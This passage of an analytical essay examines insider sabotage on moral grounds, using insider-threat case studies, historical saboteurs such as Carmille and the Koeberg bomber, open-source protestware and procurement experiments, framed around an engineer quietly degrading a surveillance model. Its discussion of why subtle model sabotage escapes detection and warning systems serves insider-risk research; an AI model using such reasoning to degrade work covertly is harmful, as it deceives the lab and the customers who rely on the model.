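| Personal traits that raised the risk | 18 of 18 | 9 of 9 |
| Stressful events beforehand | 29 of 30 | 6 of 9 |
| Worrying behaviour that others could have noticed | 27 of 30 | 9 of 9 |
| Technical warning signs that could have alerted the employer | 27 of 28 | 8 of 8 |
| Rule-breaking that the employer ignored or missed | 23 of 27 | 9 of 9 |
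| Weak controls on physical or electronic access | 28 of 30 | 8 of 8 |

Where the total is below 30 or 9, the remaining files lacked the information. Band and colleagues concluded that sabotage and espionage are "variations on the same aberrant behavior", and that similar safeguards could deter both. That conclusion goes further than their evidence. The nine spies weren't a random sample, and the team sometimes had to describe the two crimes more abstractly than the separate models did to make them match. Many kinds of misconduct involve a troubled person and a careless employer when described that generally.

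The differences between the saboteurs and the spies are more useful here. The saboteurs were mostly disgruntled, and most attacked once, often after leaving their jobs. Their employers usually discovered the attack because something stopped working. The spies kept their jobs and continued spying for years. They mostly used access their employer had given them, although they often looked at material their work didn't require. Many had debts, and several had foreign handlers who encouraged them.

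An engineer who quietly made a surveillance model worse over several months would resemble the spies in most of these respects. The engineer would need to keep the job, would use ordinary permissions and would leave every system running. But investigators often caught spies through evidence from outside the organisation. The United States identified Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who spied for Moscow, after a source in Russian intelligence supplied his file. A lone engineer acting on conscience receives no unexplained money and has no paymaster whose files a source could supply.

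Ana Montes, an analyst at the US Defense Intelligence Agency who gave secrets to Cuba for at least 16 years, comes closest to a moral objector in this material. Her lawyers said she acted from sympathy with Cuba and took no money beyond travel expenses and the cost of a laptop. At her sentencing in 2002 she condemned US policy towards the island and expressed no regret. She had become the agency's senior analyst on Cuba and passed at least one polygraph test while spying.

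Montes fits the common model poorly. Based on the best public information available, the main text of the comparison lists her as one of three spies whom stress did not affect. The other two are Leandro Aragoncillo, who passed documents to officials in the Philippines, and Ronald Hoffman, who sold software to Japanese companies. An appendix instead marks Aragoncillo and Hoffman as having had stressful events, and lists Montes and two other spies as unknown. The main text and the appendix both count six of the nine spies as affected, but the two groups of six differ.

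The finding on personal traits has a similar problem. One appendix lists Montes as having traits that raised her risk. Another sorts those traits into four kinds and lists the spies who showed each, but doesn't include her under any of them. The psychological explanation is therefore least detailed for Montes, the most clearly ideological person in the study.

### The critical path

In earlier work for the defence centre, Eric Shaw, a clinical psychologist on the comparison team, had analysed ten attacks by computer staff. He derived from them a sequence of stages that begins with an employee's personal weaknesses and ends in an attack. Shaw and Laura Sellers set out the model as the "critical path" in 2015.

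The path starts with predispositions, which Band and colleagues group into serious mental health disorders, personality problems, poor social skills or decision-making, and a history of breaking rules. In the model, these predispositions explain why one employee attacks after a demotion while a colleague in the same position does not. The categories are broad, covering addiction and violence but also shyness, poor hygiene and misuse of expenses. Psychologists looked for them in the files of people already known to have attacked, so it isn't surprising that they found at least one in every file with enough information.

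Stress comes next, from work or private life, such as a bad review, a new supervisor, debt, a divorce or a death in the family. The employee then begins to behave in ways that worry colleagues. In nine cases of disgruntled insiders that Shaw studied, the signs appeared between one and 48 months before the attack. The model's main practical appeal is that this interval gives an employer time to act.

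The employer's response is the last stage before the attack. In Shaw's cases, the period in which an active problem called for the company to intervene lasted from 12 days to 19 months. He concluded that many interventions made things worse. A manager might overlook the behaviour, or punish it and then fail to watch how the employee reacted.

Deciding which stage explains a case can be difficult, as two accounts of what appears to be the same attack show. In both, a database administrator with excellent early reviews complained to human resources about male colleagues, got no help, lost her standing and left. She later deleted data from her former employer's system, and 115 employees spent 1,800 hours restoring it. Keeney and colleagues use the case to illustrate negative events at work. They report alleged sexual remarks and a suspension after further complaints, and say the final provocation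 came when she discovered that only her bad reviews had gone to her new employer. Band and colleagues use it to illustrate personal predisposition. They emphasise a diagnosis of depression, and in their account she deleted the data when she learned that her discrimination complaint had failed.

An employer could conclude from these two accounts either that it should screen staff for illness or that it should answer their complaints. The second lesson is more relevant to an objector's employer, because this insider had used the official channels before she turned to sabotage. Another insider in the study told managers about a weakness in their systems, and they didn't fix it. He exploited it after they dismissed him.

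The path could describe past attacks well and still fail to predict new ones. To test whether it predicts them, researchers would have to score a large workforce for predispositions, stress and worrying behaviour, then wait to see whether people with high scores attacked more often than the rest. Band and colleagues recommended almost exactly this, with a checklist that researchers would apply to general personnel records, including those of people with no history of trouble. Shaw's ten cases cannot show whether the path predicts attacks, because all ten ended in one.

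### Cases that never reach the files

These studies include a saboteur only if somebody noticed the damage, recognised it as deliberate and traced it to a person, and usually only if the employer then told the police. Of the 49 insiders in the Secret Service study, 90% faced criminal charges. Most employers probably handle at least some incidents privately. In a 2006 survey of security and law enforcement executives, which Band and colleagues cite, 72% of the organisations that had suffered insider attacks said they had dealt with at least one internally, without legal action or the police.

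Sabotage enters the case files only if someone notices the damage, and this condition matters most for AI. In the Secret Service study, 63% of the attacks came to light because of an irregularity in a system or its information, and 42% because a system failed. People outside the security staff, including customers, detected 71% of them. Deleted billing records are easy to notice, but a model that performs slightly worse than it should is much harder to spot. If customers blame a hard task for the weak performance, the case is never recorded. Band and colleagues acknowledge that their sabotage sample consists mainly of attacks discovered through malfunctions, and that others may have gone unseen.

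The files also contain no comparison group. Researchers know that 80% of saboteurs had drawn attention for worrying behaviour, but not how many harmless employees did. Suppose a company has 10,000 staff, one of whom will become a saboteur, and that 10% of the others are at some point noticeably late, quarrelsome or careless. A warning system based on such behaviour would flag about 1,000 innocent people and have an 80% chance of flagging the saboteur. The chance that a flagged person is the saboteur would be about 1 in 1,250.

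This is eight times the chance for an employee picked at random, so the warning sign has some value. If 40% of ordinary staff behave this way, the chance falls to about 1 in 5,000, only twice that for a random employee. If 80% do, the sign doesn't help the company identify saboteurs. The case files show what share of saboteurs behave this way, but a company can't tell how useful the sign is without knowing the share for ordinary staff.

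The same difficulty applies to stress and resentment. Band and colleagues cite research by Kathryne Dupré and Julian Barling which found that feeling mistreated by a supervisor, often with a wish for revenge, is fairly common at work. Fear of the consequences usually holds people back. The saboteurs in the Secret Service study seem to have lacked this restraint, since 85% had not considered how severe the consequences might be. They differ from an objector who has considered the risk of prison and accepted it.

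### A contented employee with a moral objection

The Secret Service report describes about two dozen of its 49 cases in any detail, and none of those involves a moral objection to what the employer's product was for. Its list of motives has no category for such an objection, though 12% of insiders acted partly out of dissatisfaction with company policies and 12% partly out of dissatisfaction with company culture. Each group is about six people, with possible overlap. One of them may have had an ethical complaint, but "policies" could equally mean rules about working hours.

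Montes is the only one of the nine spies who clearly acted from ideology, though Ryan Anderson may have too. Anderson, a National Guard soldier who had converted to Islam, offered information about US tanks to people he believed belonged to al-Qaeda. His lawyers blamed bipolar disorder and a form of autism. Neither he nor Montes sabotaged anything. An outside group motivated and helped one saboteur in the defence centre's files, but Band and colleagues don't say what the group wanted.

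The absence of identified moral saboteurs is weak evidence that they are rare. Even if the 49 cases had been a random sample and none of the insiders had acted on conscience, the true share could still be as high as about 6%, because at that rate about one in twenty samples of this size would include no moral saboteurs. The sample wasn't random, and it probably underrepresents people who cause subtle damage and keep their jobs. Few of the organisations gave staff much reason to object to how their work was used. Nearly two-thirds were in information and telecommunications, and only one of the 49 was in the defence industry.

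MERIT's starting point applies well to an objector. An engineer may join a lab because it says it won't help with surveillance, then learn that it has signed a contract to do so. That is an unmet expectation under Moore and colleagues' definition, although all their examples concern how the employee was treated. The triggering event would be the contract, or a news report about how the customer uses the model. A manager who watches for trouble only after demotions and dismissals would miss either event.

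The findings about access apply almost unchanged, because they concern what an employer lets one person do without a second person checking, whatever that person's motive. Keeney and colleagues recommend that changes to critical systems require two people. In one of their cases, an insider altered his company's main product so that the fault would appear more than six months after he had left. This is about the closest case in the study to tampering with a model. Advice about cutting off former employees is less helpful, because an engineer who wants to sabotage a model has to do most of the work before leaving.

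The trust trap may be more dangerous with an objector than with a resentful employee, because a lab has little reason to look closely at a senior engineer with good reviews. Vetting at hiring does little about this, since it can't detect an objection to a contract that doesn't yet exist. Hanssen passed a background investigation three years before he began spying, and the navy analyst Jonathan Pollard passed a reinvestigation five years before he did. Band and colleagues observe that employers rely heavily on such screening to protect secrets, including when nuclear materials are involved.

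The warning signs apply least to engineers who object to how their work is used, since one who is otherwise content may show none except the objection itself. Lists of risky traits could add to the problem because they include "chronic complaining" and a refusal to conform to rules, and a manager using one could easily record a principled argument about a contract as a personality problem.

Punishing the engineer for arguing could then trigger the pattern in MERIT that the case files support best. The engineer, who at first objected to the contract, would now also have a damaged career and a supervisor to resent. In 57% of the Secret Service cases the insider had more than one motive, so a mixture of principle and grievance would not be unusual. The mixture would also be hard to identify afterwards, because investigators who find a reprimand in the personnel file may stop looking for other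 motives.

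## Documented and disputed cases of sabotage on moral grounds

Security researchers' case files contain no clear example of morally motivated sabotage. The best-known examples come from history and from open-source software. An official and a physicist may each have secretly held back a government project. These cases are the most similar to an engineer quietly spoiling a model, but they are also the hardest to verify. Workers at two nuclear plants did damage that they wanted people to notice, and two programmers withdrew or altered free code that others relied on.

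### René Carmille and the Vichy census of Jews

After France's defeat in 1940, René Carmille, an army comptroller and expert on punched-card machines, set up a statistical service for the collaborationist Vichy government. *Justice pour René Carmille* (Lévy, 2020) recounts that he had already criticised Nazism in print and had published an attack on German antisemitism in late 1939. But when Vichy passed its own antisemitic laws, he did not resign or openly refuse to cooperate.

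In June 1941 Vichy ordered Jews to register with the local authorities. Its Commissariat-General for Jewish Questions wanted Carmille's service to process the forms by machine, and about 110,000 of them went to his offices in Limoges and Clermont-Ferrand. According to Lévy, Carmille promised to help and then used spoken instructions to delay the work for as long as he could. By February 1944 his staff had produced only an unfinished table of totals with no names in it.

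A separate census of occupations, held in the unoccupied zone in July 1941, asked people whether they were "of Jewish race". According to Lévy, Carmille accepted the question as a decoy, but in another account he tried to keep it out and failed. His service seems never to have tabulated the answers. The only use of them Lévy mentions was to excuse a few young men from compulsory youth camps.

The Gestapo arrested Carmille because he belonged to a resistance network, not because of the delay. They had traced the network after a German communications truck blew up in Lyon. They tortured him and deported him to Dachau, where he died in January 1945. Lévy dates the arrest to 3 February 1944, while Touchelay (2010), in *La Société de statistique de Paris et les fondations de l’expertise*, dates it to 2 February. Touchelay also describes the surviving archives for these years as meagre.

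This makes the sabotage hard to prove. Spoken orders leave no written record, and Lévy is a sympathetic witness, writing in the alumni magazine of the engineering school that he and Carmille both attended. The delay also had an innocent explanation, since even clerks who followed the rules strictly would have been slow. Many of the people on the forms had been born abroad or in Alsace, which Germany had annexed, so they had no identification number for the machines to use.

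Ordinary problems can easily look like resistance, as they did in another job at the same service. The service had to check every application for a new national identity card. Planners expected this to take less than twenty days, but it took several months. Machines were scarce, thousands of forms contained errors, and one office gave the wife of Marshal Pétain, the head of state, two different numbers. Most of the delay seems to have come from start-up problems and careful checking, although some of the staff did help the Resistance. In February 1944 Carmille himself urged the police to keep his numbers on the cards, because without them the cards would be worthless as proof of identity.

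Lateness alone is therefore weak evidence. Suppose sabotaged work always runs late and 70% of honest work in such an office does too. Learning that a job was late then multiplies the odds of sabotage by only 1/0.7, or about 1.4. Odds of 1 to 10 would become 1 to 7.

Carmille's other secret activities are more persuasive evidence of intent. According to Lévy, Carmille used the service to hide a card file of demobilised soldiers, from which France could one day raise an army, and had the mobilisation files destroyed after German troops occupied the south. He also passed designs of the identity card to British intelligence and used death notices to help supply false papers to Jews and resisters. Given the risks he took, he probably stalled the Jewish registration on purpose.

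Edwin Black's *IBM and the Holocaust* (2001) made the story famous, and popular American accounts call Carmille the first hacker and say his delay saved tens of thousands of lives. Nobody can support such a number. When French police arrested 13,152 Jews in and around Paris in July 1942, they worked mainly from the Paris police's own file of foreign Jews, which Carmille did not control.

He also built tools that the regime wanted. His service helped draft a law requiring people to report every change of address, which kept the hidden army file up to date. In their official history of the service, Jean-Pierre Azéma, Raymond Lévy-Bruhl and Béatrice Touchelay judged that law one of the most efficient means of Vichy repression. In Algeria, the service used an identification code that marked Jews. A saboteur who stays in a job to obstruct one task usually has to do the others competently, and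 the regime benefits from that work.

### Heisenberg and the German bomb

The claim that Werner Heisenberg sabotaged Germany's atomic bomb project on moral grounds is larger, and the evidence for it is weaker. The German army began a uranium project in 1939, and Heisenberg, a Nobel laureate, was its leading theorist. Germany built neither a bomb nor a working reactor. Robert Jungk's *Brighter than a Thousand Suns* (1956) popularised the idea that the physicists had held back for moral reasons. The journalist Thomas Powers made the fullest case in *Heisenberg's War* (1993), arguing that Heisenberg deliberately stopped the bomb project from within by exaggerating its difficulties to officials.

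Some of Powers's evidence dates from the war itself, before the scientists had reputations to defend. In April 1941 Fritz Reiche, a Jewish physicist who had just escaped from Germany, brought a message to the United States in which his colleague Fritz Houtermans reported that Heisenberg was trying to delay the work as much as possible because he feared what would happen if it succeeded. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, recalled in his memoirs that when the scientists met him in June 1942, they asked for so little money and material that he offered them more. Powers believes they deliberately undersold the project.

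From July 1945 British intelligence held ten German scientists at Farm Hall, a country house near Cambridge, and secretly recorded their conversations. The British government released the transcripts in 1992. When the news of Hiroshima arrived, Heisenberg at first refused to believe that the bomb was atomic. His close colleague Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker suggested that the Germans had failed to build one because the physicists, on principle, had not wanted to succeed. Otto Hahn, who had co-discovered nuclear fission, replied that he did not believe this explanation.

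Heisenberg's remarks that evening fit both sides. He said he had been glad at heart to be working on a reactor and not a bomb. He also said the physicists would not have had the moral courage in 1942 to ask the government for 120,000 workers. That could mean he was reluctant to arm Hitler, or that he was afraid to promise a dictator something he might not deliver.

Much of the dispute is about whether Heisenberg knew how much uranium-235, the explosive form of uranium, a bomb needs. He told Hahn that evening that it would take about a ton. He reasoned that a bomb needs about 80 generations of splitting atoms, each twice as large as the last. A neutron that travels about 6 cm between collisions and changes direction 80 times ends up roughly √80 × 6, or 54 cm, from where it began. Heisenberg took this distance as the radius of the bomb. This was too large, because a neutron doesn't have to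 stay inside for all 80 generations. The reaction grows as long as each generation produces more neutrons than escape or are absorbed, and a sphere with a radius of less than 9 cm, weighing about 50 kg, is enough.

Hahn noticed a contradiction and asked Heisenberg why he used to say that 50 kg would be enough. Powers can cite this as a sign that Heisenberg had known the right answer all along. About a week later, Heisenberg gave the other prisoners a lecture with a much better calculation. Powers thinks Heisenberg could produce it so quickly because he already understood the physics. The physicist Jeremy Bernstein, who published an annotated edition of the transcripts, thinks Heisenberg was working the problem out properly for the first time.

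Most historians reject Powers's account, though for different reasons. Mark Walker found that army officials had concluded by early 1942 that nobody could build a bomb in time to affect the war, and that the work stayed at laboratory scale afterwards. If so, there was no bomb programme left for Heisenberg to sabotage. Paul Lawrence Rose argued that Heisenberg misunderstood the physics of a bomb and would have built one if he could. One difficulty for Rose's view is that an army report of February 1942 put the explosive needed at between 10 and 100 kg, so not everyone in the project thought a bomb would need tons.

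Two later accounts are evidence against the claim that German physicists sabotaged the bomb project on moral grounds. Max von Laue, another of the Farm Hall prisoners, wrote in 1959 that his colleagues had worked out a shared version of events in the days after Hiroshima, with Weizsäcker leading the discussion, and that he had heard no one raise an ethical point of view. Niels Bohr recalled Heisenberg's 1941 visit to occupied Copenhagen in draft letters that his family released in 2002. He wrote that Heisenberg had given him the impression that Germany was doing everything it could to develop atomic weapons.

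Heisenberg claimed less than his defenders did. He wrote in *Nature* in 1947 that circumstances had spared the German physicists from having to decide whether to try to make a bomb. This is the most believable version. He may well have been reluctant, and relieved that the project stayed small, but he never had to act on his reluctance, so this wasn't sabotage.

### Damage meant to be noticed

In May 1979, inspectors at the Surry nuclear power plant in Virginia found that someone had poured a caustic substance onto new fuel. *Attempted Damage to New Fuel Assemblies* (1979), the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's alert to other plants, reported that 62 of 64 fuel assemblies were affected. The fuel had not yet been in a reactor and was not radioactive. A company vice-president thought the damage was slight and that cleaning might take no more than two weeks, according to NZPA-Reuter's *F.B.I.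 suspects attempt to sabotage N-plant*.

In June William Kuykendall, who worked at the plant, told a local newspaper that he and a colleague had done it. NZPA-Reuter reported that he had wanted to push the company into improving safety and security. The fuel was worth $30 million and suffered no permanent damage. The Texas Observer (1981) described the two men as trainee reactor operators who held a press conference to publicise what they saw as safety problems. The NRC investigated and refuted most of their claims.

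A jury convicted Kuykendall and James Merrill of intentionally damaging a facility that supplied the public with electricity. Each received two years in prison, the minimum sentence. The judge had thrown out several other charges, including breaking and entering. The NRC told plant operators that this was mainly because the company had authorised both men to enter the plant's vital areas without an escort. Congress later made it a specific federal offence to wilfully damage a nuclear facility or its fuel, with up to ten years in prison. The NRC announced the new offence in *Section 235 and 236 Amendments to the Atomic Energy Act of 1954* (1981).

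The two men showed that trusted trainees could tamper with the fuel and go unnoticed for days. By Kuykendall's account, they did it on 27 April, ten days before the discovery. The Texas Observer reported that security analysts saw such incidents as a new phenomenon, and that research afterwards paid more attention to insiders. The industry grew more worried about people like Kuykendall, but he had asked for a different reform. Neither the report of his confession nor the NRC's notice of the convictions mentions an earlier complaint to managers, so it is unclear whether the men had tried anything milder.

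The attack on South Africa's Koeberg nuclear power station in December 1982 was far more destructive. Rodney Wilkinson planted four mines there for the African National Congress (ANC), the banned movement fighting apartheid, and set them to explode a day later, when the plant would be almost empty. He objected to the apartheid state rather than to nuclear power in particular. Daily Maverick (2020) reports that his job drawing the plant's piping gave him access to its most sensitive areas.

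Wilkinson and the ANC had agreed that no civilians should be harmed, so he had to act before the Koeberg plant started up. *Nuclear terrorism in Africa* says that an attack on the plant when it was fully operating could have spread radioactive material over a large populated area. He and the ANC knew they couldn't destroy the plant permanently and meant the attack as a political statement.

Nobody was hurt. Daily Maverick puts the damage at at least R500 million in 1982 money, and the Center for Public Integrity's *South African who attacked a nuclear plant is a hero* puts it at hundreds of millions of dollars. These figures are consistent because a rand was then worth nearly a dollar. In its daily intelligence summary, the CIA expected repairs to take three to six months.

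Intelligence services and militant groups often recruit insiders, but Wilkinson seems to have volunteered. According to the blog post *The incidental 'terrorist'*, he arrived in Zimbabwe with plans of the plant, and the ANC's armed wing first suspected him of being a spy. The Mail & Guardian reported that he joined the plant's workforce twice and had access both times. A senior executive later claimed that the authorities had foreseen an attack and identified 16 December as the likely date, though if so, they did very little in response.

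The ANC accepted responsibility, and nobody doubts that the bombing took place, but the details depend heavily on Wilkinson and his partner Heather Gray, whose account Beresford (1995) published thirteen years later. In Carrim's interview *Rodney Wilkinson*, recorded in 2018 and 2019, Wilkinson warned that he might sometimes remember the story as people had told it rather than as it happened. His motive also differed somewhat from the ANC's. According to South African History Online's *ANC attacks Koeberg nuclear power station*, the movement wanted, among other things, to show that it could operate inside South Africa and to warn off foreign investors.

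### Two programmers and their free code

Open-source software is code that anyone may use and copy. Many companies build products from hundreds of open-source components, which their computers often download automatically from public collections. The developer of a small component can therefore affect strangers' machines.

In September 2019 the programmer Seth Vargo learned that his former employer Chef, which makes software for managing servers, had a contract with US Immigration and Customs Enforcement. The agency was under heavy criticism for its treatment of migrants. Vargo removed a tool he had written, Chef Sugar, from public repositories and posted a note saying he had a moral duty to stop people from using his code for evil. Some of Chef's customers had outages because their systems relied on the tool. Chef soon restored it from a copy, which the open-source licence allowed.

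Chef's chief executive, Barry Crist, at first defended the contract, which was worth about $95,000. A few days later he announced that the company would not renew its contracts with the agency or with US Customs and Border Protection. It would also give charities an amount equal to that year's revenue from the two agencies. No objector in the other cases got a concession so quickly. The outage lasted only hours, and public criticism and internal argument probably did more than the missing code to change Crist's mind.

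Vargo explained openly what he was doing and why, so his action wasn't sabotage in the sense used here. He withdrew his own work and left no hidden fault in it. But he gave users no warning, and most of the people whose systems failed had nothing to do with immigration enforcement.

Node-ipc, a software component that passes messages between programs, had more than a million downloads a week in March 2022. That month, soon after Russia invaded Ukraine, its maintainer, Brandon Nozaki Miller, published a version with disguised code that overwrote files on computers that appeared to be in Russia or Belarus. He quickly removed the destructive part, and later versions only left a message of protest on users' machines. Other developers found the code and complained, and the security company Snyk published an analysis in mid-March.

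Nobody can tell a computer owner's politics from the computer's apparent location, which is sometimes wrong. An anonymous writer, claiming to work for an American human rights group, said that the altered package had wiped evidence of war crimes from a server in Belarus. Nobody has verified this, but it could easily have happened. The protest message also reached people far from the war. Unity, which makes software for game developers, had to fix an installer that left the message on users' desktops. Many developers who opposed the invasion still condemned Miller, because they depended on being able to trust updates from strangers.

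Neither programmer worked for the organisation he wanted to affect, so neither had a salary there to lose or a manager who could reassign the work. They hadn't promised to follow anyone's instructions, and Vargo in particular could say that he was taking back a gift, whereas an engineer who deletes an employer's code destroys someone else's property. Chef's position was also awkward because cancelling a former employee's password doesn't remove that person's control over code published under their own name.

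Sabotage is also harder to hide in open source. Anyone can inspect a new version of a public package, and strangers found Miller's change within days or weeks. Fewer people can see work done inside a company, although those who can may understand it better and know who made each change.

### What the cases have in common

| Case | Did the person object openly first? | Access | Harm | How it came out | Evidence |
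|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carmille, 1941–44 | Attacked Nazism in print, then pretended to cooperate | Head of the statistical service | Late processing of about 110,000 forms | Postwar accounts and a surviving table | Fairly good, but indirect |
| Heisenberg, 1939–45 | No | Leading theorist | None shown | Postwar claims and secret recordings | Weak |
| Surry, 1979 | No record of it | Unescorted entry to vital areas | Fuel worth $30 million needed cleaning | Inspection, then a confession | Strong for the act; motive in the men's own words |
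| Koeberg, 1982 | No record of it | Sensitive areas of the plant | At least R500 million; no injuries | The explosions; the bomber's story followed in 1995 | Strong for the act; details from memory |
| Chef, 2019 | Gave his reasons as he acted | Control of his own code | Outages for Chef's customers | He announced it | Strong, but not covert |
| node-ipc, 2022 | No record of it | Control of his own package | Overwritten files, number unknown | Developers read the code | Strong |

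The evidence is best where the person wanted the damage to be noticed, as the Surry trainees and Wilkinson did because they had a message to send. Carmille could protect people only if nobody noticed what he was doing, so he left little for historians to find. If an engineer at an AI lab announced after a scandal that they had secretly slowed down a surveillance project, their colleagues would also struggle to verify the claim. The project's delay and the engineer's self-serving account would not be enough to confirm it. Colleagues could look for notes written at the time or someone the engineer had confided in, and check whether the same team had finished similar work on time.

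People also have reasons to lie about sabotage. Officials who obstruct a government have to look loyal while it is in power, and those who served it loyally may want to claim they obstructed it once it falls. Laue's account of Farm Hall describes such claims taking shape within days. A claim of secret resistance is most suspect when it first appears after the regime has collapsed and comes from someone who would otherwise have to explain their service to it. Carmille's case is stronger partly because he never had the chance to tell the story himself.

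How far the harm spread depended more on what the person attacked than on how careful they were. Wilkinson could limit the danger because Koeberg was a power station that had not yet started up, and he could expect the building to be nearly empty at a known time. Thousands of systems had copied Vargo's and Miller's code, and neither could know who all the users were. An AI model is more like the code than the power station, particularly when a lab supplies the same weights to many customers. Carmille could aim his delay precisely at one set of forms, but the numbering system he built to help the Resistance was just as useful to the police.

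Public judgement of these saboteurs depended more on the regime they opposed than on how much damage they did. The two men at Surry did no lasting harm and went to prison. In 2016 the NRC replied to a request for its files on the case that it could not find any records (*Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request*, 2016). Wilkinson did hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of damage and is a hero to many South Africans, according to the Center for Public Integrity. The French army's administration school named its class of 2008–2009 after Carmille, as Lévy notes. Had apartheid or Vichy lasted, official histories would presumably call Wilkinson and Carmille traitors.

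People judge sabotage by its method as well as its target. Most of Miller's critics also opposed the invasion he acted against, but they still objected to his method. People tend to forgive sabotage when the regime was monstrous, no lawful route was open and the saboteur took care not to hurt bystanders. An engineer in a democracy can resign or speak to a legislator, which makes the second condition much harder to meet. The engineer also has to act before anyone knows how people will later judge the customer.

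These cases don't show how common moral sabotage is. Suppose objectors secretly interfere with 100 projects, causing spectacular damage in 10 and quiet delay in 90. If the public learns of 9 of the spectacular cases and 2 of the quiet ones, about 82% of known sabotage will be spectacular, although the true share is 10%. The public would know of the same 11 cases if there had been 900 quiet delays and only 2 had come to light. We can't tell from the known cases whether there were 90 quiet delays or 900, and some claims of quiet sabotage may be false.

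An official register would solve only part of the problem. In the 1970s the NRC listed security events at nuclear sites, including a pipe bomb at a visitors' centre in Oregon and a small homemade device at a university laboratory. Such a list can include explosions and sometimes tampering with fuel, but not deliberately slow work by people who disliked what the plant was for.

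## Surveys, experiments and procurement data on work people object to

Economists have compared the output of workers who disagree with their employer's aims with the output of those who agree. These studies include workers whether or not anything went wrong, so they don't rely on known cases of sabotage. Disagreement lowered output a little in US government contracting and a lot in an experiment with students. It is harder to tell whether any of the loss was deliberate harm.

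### Procurement officers and the president's party

Career civil servants usually keep their jobs when the presidency changes hands, but they may go from serving a party they support to one they oppose. Spenkuch, Teso and Xu (2023) used these changes in *Ideology and Performance in Public Organizations* to measure how disagreement affects an official's work.

They took US government personnel records for 1997 to 2019 and looked up the employees by name, age and location in a commercial database of registered voters. This showed the party affiliation, or lack of one, of about two-thirds of the 2.9 million employees. They measured performance among procurement officers, who select suppliers and monitor their work. Federal records show what the government expected each contract to cost, what it eventually cost, and the email address of the officer in charge. The final data covered 15,187 officers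 and about 1.08 million contracts for services and works.

Overruns averaged 18.6% of a contract's expected cost, or $18,600 on a contract expected to cost $100,000. An officer's overruns were higher by about 1.1% of the expected cost, or $1,100 on the same contract, when the president came from the other party. That is roughly 6% of the average overrun. Given statistical error, the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3% to 1.9% of the expected cost.

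Spenkuch and colleagues compared each officer with the same officer in other years, so the result doesn't depend on one party having more careful officers. It also doesn't depend on one president's contracts being more expensive. Relative to Republican officers' overruns, Democratic officers' overruns fell when Barack Obama succeeded George W. Bush and rose when Donald Trump succeeded Obama. The effect was about the same size both times, and the two groups had not started to diverge before the change of president.

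Most of the effect came from contracts worth at least $25,000, where the extra overrun was 1.8% of the initial value. For smaller contracts, the effect was too small to distinguish from zero. Larger contracts tend to be more complex, so more depends on the officer's effort and judgement. Contracts that the government expected to last about five months or more also finished later when the officer was from the other party.

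Spenkuch and colleagues considered three explanations. The first was that managers give harder contracts to officers from the other party, but the number, size and expected difficulty of an officer's contracts did not change with the president. The second was that good work earns fewer promotions under an unfriendly administration, and they found no sign of that. The third was morale, and they call their evidence for it suggestive. In 5.6 million responses to an annual survey of federal staff, employees who were likely to be Democrats said they worked harder and found their work more important under a Democratic president. The survey was anonymous, so the researchers estimated each person's politics from sex, minority status and department.

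The researchers did not test sabotage as an explanation. An officer who stops chasing a late supplier causes the same overrun whether the motive is discouragement or a wish to embarrass the president. If one officer in ten secretly let costs grow by an extra 11% and the other nine worked as usual, the average would also rise by 1.1%. The data would be even less likely to reveal a few spectacular acts of sabotage, because the researchers capped the most extreme values to keep them from distorting the averages.

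Low morale is still the simpler explanation, since it requires no plan or deception. Political appointees sometimes suspect deliberate resistance. In 2020 Michael Caputo, a spokesman for the US health department, accused the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention of harbouring a "resistance unit" and of sedition. The procurement data cover different staff and can't show whether he was right, but a loss of about 1% doesn't look like widespread resistance.

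Party membership is also a crude measure of whether people object to their work. A Democratic officer who dislikes a Republican president may have nothing against a contract for cleaning up hazardous waste. An engineer who thinks a surveillance system will harm protesters objects to the work itself, and could react more strongly. The study also excludes the Department of Defense, whose personnel records don't identify individual staff.

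### Writing letters for the other candidate

*Motivating Agents* (Carpenter and Gong, 2013) describes an experiment in which some people did work that directly served a cause they opposed. Carpenter and Gong recruited 207 students at Middlebury College in Vermont during the 2012 presidential election, having surveyed their politics a few weeks earlier. The students first spent 15 minutes addressing and stuffing letters for the college, without pay, which showed how fast each of them could work. They then spent 15 minutes preparing letters to independent voters in Ohio for either Barack Obama or Mitt Romney. Carpenter and Gong assigned the candidates at random, so about half the students worked for the one they opposed.

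Some students received a flat $20. Others received $20 plus either 50 cents or a dollar for each letter they completed. The table shows the average number of completed letters.

| | Flat $20 | $20 plus payment per letter |
|---|---|---|
| Worked for the candidate they supported | 14.7 | 16.6 |
| Worked for the candidate they opposed | 6.3 | 11.8 |

Across both pay schemes, students completed an average of 15.6 letters for a candidate they supported and 9.1 for one they opposed. About a third of those working for a candidate they opposed completed no letters, compared with one person in the other group. The remaining opponents averaged 13.7 letters. If all the opponents had worked at that pace, the gap would have been about two letters instead of six and a half, so refusal accounts for roughly 70% of the gap.

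Refusing was easy in this experiment because the flat payment didn't depend on output and nobody's career was at stake. The experimenters could see an empty pile of envelopes, so leaving the work undone was much closer to open refusal than to sabotage.

Paying per letter raised opponents' output by 86% and supporters' output by 13%, and it offset about two-thirds of what the campaign lost when an opponent worked for it. Money therefore had more influence on people who disliked the cause than one might expect from the models of dissenting workers. But the payment was for letters, which are easy to count. A bonus for finishing a surveillance model on time might persuade a reluctant engineer to meet the deadline but do nothing to ensure that the model works.

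Strength of feeling mattered too. In the earlier survey, Carpenter and Gong had offered students a chance at $100, which they could keep or share with a campaign. Students who kept it all, whom the researchers treated as nearly indifferent to the election, averaged 12.8 letters. Those who had given money and then had to work for the other side averaged 7.3, or 43% fewer. Opposition reduced output by more than support increased it. This comparison is less reliable than the main one, because students who give money to campaigns may differ from other students in other ways.

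The experiment measured how many letters students completed, not whether anyone spoiled them on purpose. A student who copied twelve wrong addresses would have done more harm to the campaign than one who sat idle. To measure deliberate spoiling, researchers would have to give participants a secret way to ruin letters and charge them a fee for using it, so that nobody would do it through carelessness or laziness. They would also have to let participants refuse openly. Otherwise they couldn't distinguish people who preferred sabotage to refusing from people who had no other way to avoid helping.

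### Unfair treatment as a cause of sabotage

Psychologists who study workplace sabotage usually start with anger as the explanation. In *Sabotage in the workplace*, Ambrose, Seabright and Schminke (2002) found that injustice was the most common cause of sabotage. They distinguished injustice in pay and other things people receive from injustice in how an organisation makes decisions and in how people treat one another. Employees who felt mistreated by someone were more likely to retaliate, while those who felt they had received less than they deserved were more likely to try to restore fairness. Each kind of injustice added to the severity of the sabotage.

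The closest match for an engineer who objects to a surveillance contract is injustice in how the organisation makes decisions, for example, if managers promised to consult staff about military customers and then signed a contract in secret.

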